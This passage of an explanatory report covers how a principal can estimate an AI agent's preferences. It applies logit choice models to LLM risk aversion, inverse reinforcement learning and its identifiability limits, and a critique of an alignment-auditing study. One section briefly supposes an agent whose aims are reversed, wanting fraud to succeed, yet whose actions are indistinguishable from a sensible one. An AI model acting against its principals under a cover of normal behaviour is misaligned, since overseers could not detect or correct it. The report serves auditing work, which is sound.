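| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.003 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
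| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 | 1.48 | 0.12 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

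All twelve were risk averse, but to quite different degrees. To move from a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10% to one with a standard deviation of 20%, Qwen 3 (8B) would need about one extra percentage point of return, and Ministral 3 would need about four.

The scales differ even more, so raw coefficients can't be compared directly. The coefficient on risk, −κ × β, is about 19 times as large for Gemma 4 as for Llama 3.1 (8B), even though Llama is twice as risk averse.

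### When a third option changes the odds

The last column of the table concerns a property of the logit model called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing A over B depend only on A and B. If an agent takes the fast flight twice as often as the slow one, it should still do so when the page also lists a third flight that is worse than both. Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the original two. A score of 1 means that the odds between the original two did not change, and a score of 0.5 means that they changed by a factor of three.

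No model scored 1, and seven of the twelve scored below 0.6. On other tests, all twelve favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and they rarely ranked portfolios in a cycle. So the order of their preferences was fairly stable, but the strength of those preferences depended on the other options on the menu. Probabilities estimated from a booking agent's choices between two flights may therefore be badly wrong for a page of thirty, even if the agent ranks the flights the same way.

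The scores exaggerate some of the differences between models because they depend on each model's scale. Gemma 4's score of 0.12 corresponds to a change of about 2.7 in the log odds, which at its scale is roughly 1.8 percentage points of expected return. The same calculation gives roughly four points for Llama 3.1 (8B), even though it has the best score. These conversions are approximate because the scores are averages over many menus.

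An option's position in the list mattered most when the options were close. Among the seven models with public weights, position decided none of the choices where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% of the choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of the choices between portfolios with equal fitted utility.

Wording also affected the estimates. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same figures more compactly, Ministral 3's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, close to that of most other models. The β for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost no risk aversion, and Gemma 4's barely changed. A principal should therefore treat a single estimate as specific to the model and wording tested until other wordings have given similar results.

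### Answers given before reasoning

Scores match utilities exactly only when the answer is one token long. Buchanan and Foster say they measure a model's default preference on a question, before it deliberates.

If a model reasons before answering, the scores on the final token depend on that reasoning. By then the model may put almost all the probability on one answer, and most of the variation between runs comes from differences in the reasoning. The analyst can still count choices and fit a logit model, but the token formula no longer guarantees that a logit model is the right one.

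In a small test on four models, reasoning changed the estimates in different directions:

| Model | β without reasoning | β with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

Reasoning did not remove the effect of position either. Dividing the position coefficient by the scale shows that, for Llama 3.1, appearing first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 with it. All four models are small, and reasoning may remove such effects in stronger ones. A booking agent that searches and compares fares before buying needs its own estimate, with reasoning switched on. Such an agent also makes a series of linked decisions, which a model of one-off choices does not describe.

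### Installing a preference and recovering it

Estimates of preferences are hard to check because the true preferences are unknown. Buchanan and Foster avoided this problem by creating models with known preferences. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) so that the gap between its scores for "A" and "B" matched the utility difference implied by a chosen β, then estimated β from portfolio pairs that were not in the training data.

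| | Nearly neutral towards risk | More averse to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Target β | 0.000100 | 0.004500 |
| Estimated β | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Standard error | 0.000003 | 0.000017 |

The estimates are close enough for practical purposes, though their tiny differences from the targets are real. By Buchanan and Foster's own standard errors, the first target is about four standard errors from its estimate and the second about three and a half. Both therefore lie outside the 95% intervals, although Buchanan and Foster state that they lie within them. The standard errors measure only how precisely the formula fits the scores.

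Training on the utility differences alone lowered the stability scores from 0.92 to 0.36 for the nearly neutral model and 0.59 for the more averse one. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for changing the odds between two options when a third appeared, for favouring one position, and for several other inconsistencies. With these penalties, the scores were 0.95 and 0.80. A principal who installs a preference should therefore repeat the consistency tests afterwards, because training can produce the intended preference while making other choices less stable.

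The experiment shows that the procedure recovers the right β, even on new pairs, when a model's scores follow the assumed utility formula. It also shows that fine-tuning can give a model a chosen attitude to risk, at least for this kind of question. But the training target and the estimator use the same formula, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces preferences of that form. An agent might refuse any layover over six hours and otherwise buy the cheapest ticket. A logit model fitted to its choices would still give a dollar value for its time, but that value would predict its bookings poorly.

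In a harder test, researchers would give an agent a rule like that one and check whether the analyst notices that the model fits badly. In another, they would train an agent to value an hour at $40 when choosing between two flights, then estimate *v* from full searches in which the agent reasons before it buys.

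## Inferring objectives from sequences of actions

A booking agent that passes up a $500 fare may find it too expensive, or may expect a cheaper one tomorrow. An analyst who uses a choice model that compares only today's flights assumes that every refusal is a judgement about price and time, so the estimate of *v* can be badly wrong for an agent that plans ahead. When one decision affects later ones, the analyst has to separate an action's immediate value from the value of the options it creates.

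### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a company's agent books one trip after another and is always in one of two states: looking for a fare, or holding one that the airline has reserved. While looking, it can wait or place a hold. While holding, it can wait or buy, and after buying it starts looking for a fare for the next trip.

The transitions describe how the next state depends on the current state and action, sometimes with an element of chance. Here, waiting leaves the state unchanged and the other actions switch it. The reward r(s, a) is the immediate value of taking action a in state s. Suppose the rewards are 0 for waiting, −1 for placing a hold and 2 for buying, in units set by the noise in the agent's choices. A discount factor γ of 0.9 makes a reward count 10% less for each step of delay.

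### One model from two fields

Econometricians call models of this kind dynamic discrete choice models. The classic example is John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines. In each period, a manager either keeps an engine, whose running costs depend on its mileage, or pays to replace it, which resets the mileage to zero. Computer scientists developed inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed sequences of actions, for problems such as learning to drive from expert drivers.

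Both fields have to explain why a chooser does different things in the same state. Rust added noise to the value of each action, as in a random utility model. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the chooser instead earns a bonus for spreading its choices across actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts lead to the same equations, given matching conventions for the noise and the bonus:

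Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[W(s′)]

W(s) = log(sum of e^(Q(s, a)) over all actions).

Q is the total value of taking an action and then continuing as usual. W is the value of being in a state, and s′ is the next state. The probability of taking action a in state s, P(a in s), follows the logit formula, with total values in place of one-off utilities. Economists call the two lines above a soft Bellman equation, because the logarithm of the sum is a smoothed version of the maximum.

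Solving for the booking agent gives W = 8.99 when it is looking and W = 10.52 when it is holding. The agent places a hold 59% of the time when looking and buys 65% of the time when holding.

No record of states and actions can distinguish the noise account from the bonus account. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, describe the same equations in models of how drivers choose routes, and warn that results do not mean the same thing just because the mathematics is the same. They also stress that the state must contain everything relevant to the next decision. This is hard to satisfy for a language model, whose next step can depend on any part of a long transcript. If the agent buys sooner after a complaint and the analyst records only "looking" or "holding", the effect of the complaint ends up in the estimated reward.

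### From choice probabilities to rewards

Rust's algorithm solved the whole model again for each trial set of parameters. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut that starts from the choice probabilities. Kang describes it in three steps, which work as follows for the booking agent.

1. *Estimate the choice probabilities.* The analyst counts how often the agent takes each action in each state, which gives 59.3% for placing a hold and 65.1% for buying. The same record provides the transitions.

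2. *Convert them into differences in total value.* Under the logit formula, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the gap between their total values. Placing a hold is therefore worth log(0.593 ÷ 0.407) = 0.38 more than waiting, and buying is worth 0.62 more than waiting.

3. *Solve for the rewards.* The analyst first has to fix the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor. If waiting is worth zero, then W(s) = γ × E[W(s′)] − log P(wait in s). Waiting leaves the state unchanged, so W when looking is −log(0.407) ÷ 0.1 = 8.99, and the same calculation gives 10.52 when holding. The total value of placing a hold is 8.09 + 0.38 = 8.47. Subtracting the value of what follows, 0.9 × 10.52, leaves a reward of −1. The same subtraction for buying leaves 2.

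The procedure recovers the right rewards, but only because waiting really was worth zero in this example.

### Why other rewards fit equally well

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much the data leave open in dynamic discrete choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the corresponding result for maximum-entropy models. Even when the analyst knows the transitions, the discount factor and every choice probability exactly, the rewards that fit are all those of the form

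r(s, a) = log P(a in s) + W(s) − γ × E[W(s′)],

where W can be any function of the state. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting. With n states and k actions there are n × k rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state sum to one, so the data supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. In the booking example, two probabilities have to determine four rewards, which leaves one free number per state.

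Two reward functions therefore produce the same choices exactly when they differ by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for some function Φ. This is the potential shaping that measures such as EPIC remove before comparing rewards. Let Φ be 0 when the agent is looking and 5 when it is holding, and call the original rewards A and the shaped ones B:

| State and action | Next state | Reward A | Shaping term | Reward B | Total value under A | Total value under B |
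|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking, wait | Looking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.09 | 8.09 |
| Looking, place a hold | Holding | −1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8.47 | 8.47 |
| Holding, wait | Holding | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 9.47 | 4.47 |
| Holding, buy | Looking | 2 | −5 | −3 | 10.09 | 5.09 |

When the agent is holding a fare, reward B lowers both total values by 5, so the gap between them is still 0.62 and the agent still buys 65% of the time. When it is looking, the total values don't change. An agent with reward A dislikes placing holds and likes buying, while an agent with reward B has the opposite preferences. Both agents choose each action with the same probability in each state, so even an unlimited record of their actions wouldn't distinguish them.

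Setting W to zero everywhere gives a third solution, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the agent plans ahead or maximises anything.

Some algorithms choose among these solutions without making the choice obvious. Cao and colleagues show that a common version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which makes the probability of a path depend on the sum of its rewards, in effect treats the chooser as short-sighted. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is designed to separate reward from shaping using the data. Kang shows that this can succeed if the reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic and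 connect the states suitably, and training reaches an exact optimum. The booking example fails the first condition because it rewards an action, buying.

The discount factor is also a problem, because choices alone do not identify it and researchers usually just assume a value (Abbring and Daljord, 2020). With waiting still set to zero, an analyst who assumed 0.5 instead of 0.9 would infer from the same bookings that a hold is worth 0.22 and a purchase 0.78, which would make it seem that the agent likes holds.

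### Setting "do nothing" to zero

Economists usually choose one solution by setting the payoff of some action to zero, often doing nothing or staying out of a market. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not rule out any pattern of choices. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) calls the same step "not innocuous", because it can change predictions.

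Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a test that reconciles the two views. A normalisation is harmless for a given question if the answer is the same under every equivalent solution. In Gao's example, a day warms from 1°C to 11°C, which is a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvin, so the percentage depends on where the scale puts zero. The statement that an agent likes buying twice as much as it dislikes placing a hold fails the test for the same reason.

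Zero profit may be a reasonable guess for a firm outside a market, but setting an AI agent's payoff for waiting to zero is an assumption about the effects of its training. A developer may have penalised long transcripts, which would reduce the payoff from every extra step, or given partial credit for a reserved fare. A penalty that is the same in every state and for every action is harmless, because adding a constant to all rewards leaves the choices unchanged. The zero assumption becomes a problem when the payoff from waiting differs between states.

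A small error in the assumed rewards can cause a much larger error in the inferred ones. Suppose the agent has reward B, under which the reward for waiting is −0.5 points when it is holding a fare and 0 when it is looking. An analyst who assumes both are 0 will recover reward A. The assumption is off by half a point in one state, but the inferred reward for placing a hold is off by 4.5 points and the inferred reward for buying is off by 5. The error grows because the agent can wait indefinitely, and half a point per step, discounted at 0.9, adds up to 5.

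### Which predictions survive

An analyst who wants to predict what the agent will do after something changes may not need to know its true rewards. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) worked out which predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. The booking example illustrates this. In each cell, the first figure is how often the agent places a hold when looking, and the second is how often it buys when holding.

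| Change | Prediction from reward A | Prediction from reward B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59%, 65% | 59%, 65% |
| Buying is worth 1 point more | 70%, 76% | 70%, 76% |
| The payoff from placing a hold halves | 66%, 70% | 34%, 48% |
| A held fare expires if the agent waits | 55%, 88% | 83%, 8% |

Adding an amount the analyst can specify in advance is safe, since A and B still differ only by shaping. Removing an action is also safe if the transitions for the remaining actions stay the same. Changing one action's payoff by a percentage is generally not safe. For example, halving the payoff from a hold makes it less unpleasant under reward A and less attractive under reward B, so the two predictions move in opposite directions.

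Changes in the transitions or the discount factor are generally unsafe too. When held fares expire, waiting and buying both return the agent to looking, so the choice depends only on their immediate rewards. The last row assumes that the rewards are given for the actions themselves. If reward B instead came from points for arriving at a hold and a deduction for leaving it, the deduction would also apply when a hold expired, and the predictions from A and B would agree again. We cannot tell from the original bookings which version is right.

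Real studies have the same problem. Rust predicted how often managers would replace engines at different replacement costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the prediction for a 10% rise in that cost, which higher wages might cause, depends on the normalisation. They also re-examined a model of how American landowners decide whether to plant crops. The model assumed that some of the costs of switching land use were zero, but data on land prices rejected that assumption. The original and corrected models agreed on how land use responds in the long run to crop returns, but they predicted opposite changes in land use after a rise in replanting costs, similar to a fertiliser tax.

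*v* itself is easier to learn. Suppose the reward is a fixed part for each state and action, plus the fare and the hours, each multiplied by a coefficient. Suppose also that fares move independently of what the agent does. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if such outside conditions vary enough, the data identify the coefficients but not the fixed parts. Since *v* is the ratio of two coefficients, a principal could learn it without knowing what the agent gets from placing a hold. Predictions of how the agent would act if fares were more volatile also remain valid. These results depend on the reward formula being right, and it would be wrong for an agent that simply refuses long layovers.

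### Watching the agent under different rules

The principal can avoid assuming an anchor by watching the same agent under two sets of rules. In the test environment, held fares expire if the agent waits. Waiting and buying then lead to the same state, so the log odds between them equal the difference in their immediate rewards. That difference is 2 under reward A and −2.5 under reward B, so the agent's choices readily distinguish the two rewards.

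The other rewards follow from the original records. If the immediate reward for buying is 2 higher than for waiting, but its total value was only 0.62 higher under the old rule, then moving from holding to looking must have reduced the agent's discounted future value by 1.38. Placing a hold must have increased it by the same amount, so the immediate reward for placing a hold, relative to waiting, is 0.38 − 1.38 = −1. The choice probabilities also imply that waiting has the same reward in both states. The only remaining unknown is a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect any choice.

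Cao and colleagues state the general condition. Take any two functions of the state, w for the first environment and w̃ for the second, and suppose that

w(s) − γ × E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ × Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment's discount factor and transitions. If this is possible only when at least one of the functions is constant, the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing", and the two sets of choices identify the reward up to a constant. The expiring holds meet the condition. So would a change in the agent's discount factor, but a principal usually has no direct way to change that.

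A pair of environments can meet the condition and still be of little practical use. If a held fare expired only once in a hundred waits, A and B would predict buying rates that differ by about one percentage point, and the principal would need roughly ten thousand decisions to tell them apart reliably. Cao and colleagues likewise note that solving the equations can magnify small errors in the estimated probabilities. The principal should therefore change the rules drastically.

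Deadlines can also help distinguish between rewards. With one decision left and nothing at stake afterwards, an agent with reward A would place a hold 27% of the time and one with reward B 97% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that a short horizon is enough if the reward does not change over time, the agent can reach every state, and its actions lead to sufficiently varied mixtures of states. In the booking example, two decisions are enough.

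The analyst must also know what the final state is worth to the agent. If the agent with reward B lost 5 points for reaching the deadline with an unused hold, it too would place a hold 27% of the time. The airline's terms do not determine that value for an AI agent, so the analyst must still make an assumption, now about the end of the sequence.

Both approaches assume that the agent has the same reward under both rules, knows which rule applies and replans accordingly. The wording of a prompt can shift a language model's choices, so a new description of the hold policy might affect them through its wording as well as through the changed transitions. A principal can test for this by describing the old rule in new words and seeing whether the 59% and 65% stay the same.

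### What newer estimators add

Real agents have far more than two states and two actions, and recent work has mostly made the three steps practical at that scale. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* presents GenPQR, which estimates the choice probabilities with any standard classifier and then finds the rewards by solving one linear equation with standard regression.

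GenPQR also lets the analyst anchor on the average reward across actions in each state instead of the reward of one action. This helps when an agent almost never waits, which leaves little data on waiting. In experiments, GenPQR was more stable than an earlier method, DeepPQR, when the anchor action was rare or there were many actions. The average can also come from a separate set of recorded outcomes. A developer might use logged training scores, although an agent doesn't necessarily act on the score used to train it.

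Some questions can be answered without an anchor. If the transitions and discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits the data gives the same difference in value between two policies. A principal could therefore estimate how much value the agent would lose, under its own reward, by switching from its current booking rule to the one the company prefers.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add valid confidence intervals. Flexible machine-learning methods usually come without them, and older econometric methods provide them only if the analyst has specified the right formula for the reward. The new intervals cover differences between policies, normalised rewards, and the value an agent would obtain if it replanned with fewer actions available. They still assume a known discount factor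 and the soft Bellman model. An interval around a normalised reward also treats the anchor as correct, so it can be narrow and still centred on reward A when the agent has reward B.

### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models that they had trained to be less toxic. They had used a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew what the inferred reward should look like.

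For each of the 99,000 prompts in a public collection, they generated one continuation of about 20 tokens with the original model and another with the detoxified one. They then looked for a reward function that usually scored the detoxified model's text higher. The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters.

The method treats a whole continuation as a single action with no later consequences, so the problem of shaping does not arise. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

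reward = θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + …,

where the features are a language model's internal representation of the text and do not change during the fit. The probability that one text beats the other follows the logit formula. The analysis is Bayesian and begins with a prior, in which each weight has an independent bell curve centred on zero. The data turn this into a posterior, which describes the weights that remain plausible. Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

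The inferred reward ranked the detoxified model's text higher in 75% of pairs for Llama 3.2 1B and 77% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate helpfulness test, both figures were about 73%.

Bou and colleagues then retrained the original Llama 3.2 1B on the inferred rewards. With the rewards from rounds two to five, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true classifier. With the reward from round one, the model produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which were non-toxic but useless. Retraining is a more demanding test than predicting more pairs, because it pushes a model towards whatever the reward scores highly, including text unlike anything in the data.

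### What a shrinking posterior measures

Bou and colleagues also claim that their sequential method reduces non-identifiability. They cite the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which measures the volume of plausible weights. It was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five sequential rounds. Accuracy was almost the same, at 76.0% and 75.2%.

The change looks very large partly because there are so many weights. Llama 3.2 1B represents each token with 2,048 numbers. If the reward has one weight for each, a drop of 701 means that the variance of a typical weight fell by 29%. Bou and colleagues also report that the posterior is tighter for the 8B model, at −1,285, but that model has 4,096 numbers per token. On the same assumption, a typical weight has a variance of 0.73 for the 8B model and 0.65 for the 1B model, so the larger model's posterior is wider per weight.

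Exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts. If both analyses used the same pairs, the gap between −196 and −897 must come from the approximation or the fitting procedure. If the single round used fewer pairs, the gap may come from the additional data in the five-part analysis, which would reduce sampling error whether or not the weights are identified.

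The approximation is the more serious problem. To make the calculation manageable, Bou and colleagues assume that the weights are independent in the posterior. Suppose that a flight's reward has one weight for being non-stop and another for leaving at a convenient time, and that every non-stop flight in the data leaves at a convenient time. We can infer the sum of the two weights from the choices, but not their difference.

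If the two weights each have a prior variance of 1, and the data amount to 100 measurements of their sum, each with a noise variance of 1, then the variance of their difference in the exact posterior is still 2, the same as in the prior. The independent approximation gives 0.02. The reported volume therefore shrinks even in a direction about which the data contain no information, and it would keep shrinking with every round.

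The linear form has a similar effect. More data will concentrate the posterior around the best weighted sum of the chosen features, even if the true reward is not such a sum. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the form is restrictive and that weak features can hide the structure of a task.

Their other evidence is mixed. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward ranked an affected text above an unaffected one 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 55% to 58% for a toxicity score, so it is useful for spotting unusual inputs. The correlation of 0.989 they report between this variance and a text's distance from the training data is weaker evidence, because with a linear reward the variance is a weighted sum of squared features and rises with distance almost automatically.

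The retraining experiment shows that the later rewards were good enough for detoxification. Other rewards might also have worked, and round one may have failed because it used only a fifth of the data.

A more direct check would be to repeat the analysis with priors centred on different values. In the flight example, the estimated sum of the two weights would be the same each time, but the estimated difference between them would stay at the value set by the prior, even though the approximation gives a tiny variance.

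## Separating aims from beliefs, ability and error

Most methods for inferring *v* or a reward function assume that the agent knows the relevant facts and picks its best option, apart from random noise. But a choice depends on what the agent wants, believes and can do, so an analyst who is wrong about one of these will draw the wrong conclusion about another.

### Two agents with the same record

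Suppose a company's agent pays invoices and escalates an invoice to a human when it thinks the chance of fraud exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the costs. If a review costs $20 and a missed fraud costs $100, a review is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 20%.

One agent has a threshold of 20% and accurate beliefs. Another has a threshold of 40% because it treats a missed fraud as only 2.5 times as bad as a review. But it also thinks fraud is twice as likely as it really is.

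| True chance of fraud | Accurate agent's belief | Overestimating agent's belief | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | Approve |
| 15% | 15% | 30% | Approve |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | Escalate |
| 45% | 45% | 90% | Escalate |

The two agents escalate the same payments, so no one can tell them apart from a record of ordinary payments. A company that wants a 20% threshold would be happy with either. But if someone gave the overestimating agent better fraud data, it would start approving payments with a 20% to 40% chance of fraud, although its aims had not changed.

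### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The analyst sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that produces π from it, such as the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

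An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They then give three trivial explanations that fit any policy:

- Every reward is zero, and the planner always produces the observed policy.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
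- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The trivial explanations are close to the simplest possible. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code are enough to build each trivial explanation from the policy, so each is at most slightly more complex.

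An agent that wants to prevent fraud and plans sensibly makes the same decisions as one that wants fraud to succeed but always chooses the action that is worst for its own aims. The two descriptions differ only in the sign of the agent's goal and whether it maximises or minimises that goal, so a preference for simpler explanations hardly favours either.

A weaker part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the trivial ones. They support it by noting that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what is rational, but this evidence may not carry over to an AI agent. The argument from the reversed explanation does not rely on this conjecture, though it does assume a reasonable choice of programming language, since a contrived one could give any explanation a short program.

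Changing the environment's rules helped to choose between rewards A and B for the booking agent, but it does not help here, because an agent with reversed aims and a reversed planner behaves like the sensible agent under the new rules too.

Someone who knows an agent's whole policy can predict its behaviour without knowing which explanation is right, because all the explanations imply the same policy. But correcting the agent, or building a second system that serves its aims, depends on which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the second system does, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the first agent's behaviour.

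### What further assumptions can supply

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which no observation of behaviour can supply. People make such assumptions constantly. For example, someone who sees a traveller run for a train and miss it assumes that the traveller wanted to catch it.

In the payment example, such assumptions go some of the way. If the agent does not work against its own aims, the reversed explanation is out. If it cares only about review costs and fraud losses, so are the trivial ones. But the analyst is still left with a whole range of possibilities:

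threshold = 20% × *k*, and believed chance = true chance × *k*,

for any *k* above 0 and below 5. Accurate beliefs would make *k* equal to 1. That assumption settles the question the company cares about, and nothing in the payment record supports it.

Another approach is to learn the planner from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps in 2019 and ran into significant practical difficulties. A principal could try something similar with an AI agent by giving it tasks with stated payoffs and observing how it plans, but would have to assume that the agent plans the same way when it follows its own defaults.

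### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Any assumption about how an agent plans will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small error can distort the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors leave the inferred reward essentially correct. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far off the other errors can make it, using a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1.

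| The analyst's error | What can happen to the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong amount of noise in a logit or maximum-entropy model | It still ranks all policies correctly |
| Uses a logit model for an agent that takes its best actions most often but is not otherwise logit | It has the right best policies but may misrank others |
| Assumes perfect optimality, and the agent departs from it | Even the best policies may be wrong |
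| Slightly wrong discount factor or transitions | The distance can reach about 0.5 |
| Slightly wrong choice probabilities | The distance can come close to 1 |

A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two standardised rewards, and a distance of 1 means they are opposites. The 2024 paper proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what Skalse and Abate supposed in the 2022 paper.

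The booking agent with a discount factor of 0.9 shows how this can happen. An analyst who assumes 0.91 will regard some rewards as equivalent because they differ only by shaping. But shaping that cancels out at 0.91 doesn't quite cancel out at 0.9. If the shaping gives holding a fare a score of 500, it leaves an extra 5 points for every step that ends with a held fare. An agent trained on that reward with a discount factor of 0.9 would hold fares forever instead of buying one.

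The example depends on rewards in the hundreds, and a sensible restriction rules it out. If the analyst sets the reward for waiting to zero, which was correct in that example, assuming 0.91 changes the inferred reward for placing a hold only from −1 to about −1.2, and the reward for buying from 2 to about 2.2. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

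Errors in the estimated choice probabilities are most likely to reverse the inferred preference when the agent is nearly indifferent. Suppose one agent escalates 50.1% of payments of a certain kind and another escalates 49.9%. Under a logit model, they have opposite preferences for those payments, but a thousand observations of each would not reliably distinguish them. If an agent escalated 90%, the same sampling error would not reverse the inferred preference.

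These are worst cases, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors.

An agent may have wrong beliefs about transitions. If it thinks held fares often expire and the analyst uses the airline's actual rules, the analyst's transitions will differ from the ones the agent acts on. The analyst can also be wrong about which options were available, and Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that such errors can be catastrophic. Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward can fit the effects of unavailable options as if they were preferences. If the payment agent could not escalate at weekends, for example, the fitted reward might show a weekend preference for approving payments.

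### Asking for beliefs

Econometricians often deal with these problems by collecting data besides people's choices. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Manski argued that economists should ask people what probabilities they assign to events, rather than assume what they expect, and analyse the answers together with their choices.

In the payment example, the company would ask each agent to estimate the chance of fraud before each decision. The accurate agent would switch from approving payments to escalating them when its estimate reached 20%, and the overestimating agent would switch at 40%. Comparing the estimates with actual fraud rates would also show which agent overestimates fraud.

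The key assumption is that the agent bases its decision on the probability it states. A language model might state a well-calibrated probability but decide on some other basis. Asking for a probability may also change the decision by drawing the agent's attention to fraud, so the company should check that the agent escalates the same payments when it isn't asked for one.

### Radiologists with different skill

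*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) separated radiologists' preferences from their ability using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. The radiologists decided whether each patient had pneumonia. The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis and returned with pneumonia within ten days.

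The design relies on patients reaching radiologists more or less at random within the same place and time, so that differences in results come from the radiologists. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed diagnosis from 0.2% to 1.8%.

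If all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. In fact they missed more. The reasoning is easy to see with two payment agents that each handle 1,000 random payments, 100 of them fraudulent:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payments escalated | 150 | 200 |
| Frauds caught | 80 | 60 |
| Frauds missed | 20 | 40 |
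| False alarms | 70 | 140 |

The second agent does worse on both kinds of error, so a different threshold cannot explain its results. It must be worse at recognising fraud. If it had escalated 200 payments and missed only ten frauds, it could have had the same skill as the first agent and a lower threshold.

Chan and colleagues estimated skill and preference by fitting a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal passes a cutoff. Skill, measured as the correlation between the signal and the true condition, averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, with a range of 5.60 to 7.91. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

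How cautious an agent should be also depends on its skill. Because missing a diagnosis is so harmful, a radiologist who is less sure what an X-ray shows should diagnose more patients. An agent that escalates many payments may likewise be compensating for poor information, and forcing it to escalate less could make its decisions worse.

These estimates depend on the model's assumed form and on each radiologist choosing the best cutoff for their skill and preferences. A radiologist who overestimated the risk of pneumonia would look in the results like one who particularly disliked missing it. So although the design separates preferences from skill, it would not distinguish the accurate payment agent from the overestimating one.

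### Testing judges for prediction mistakes

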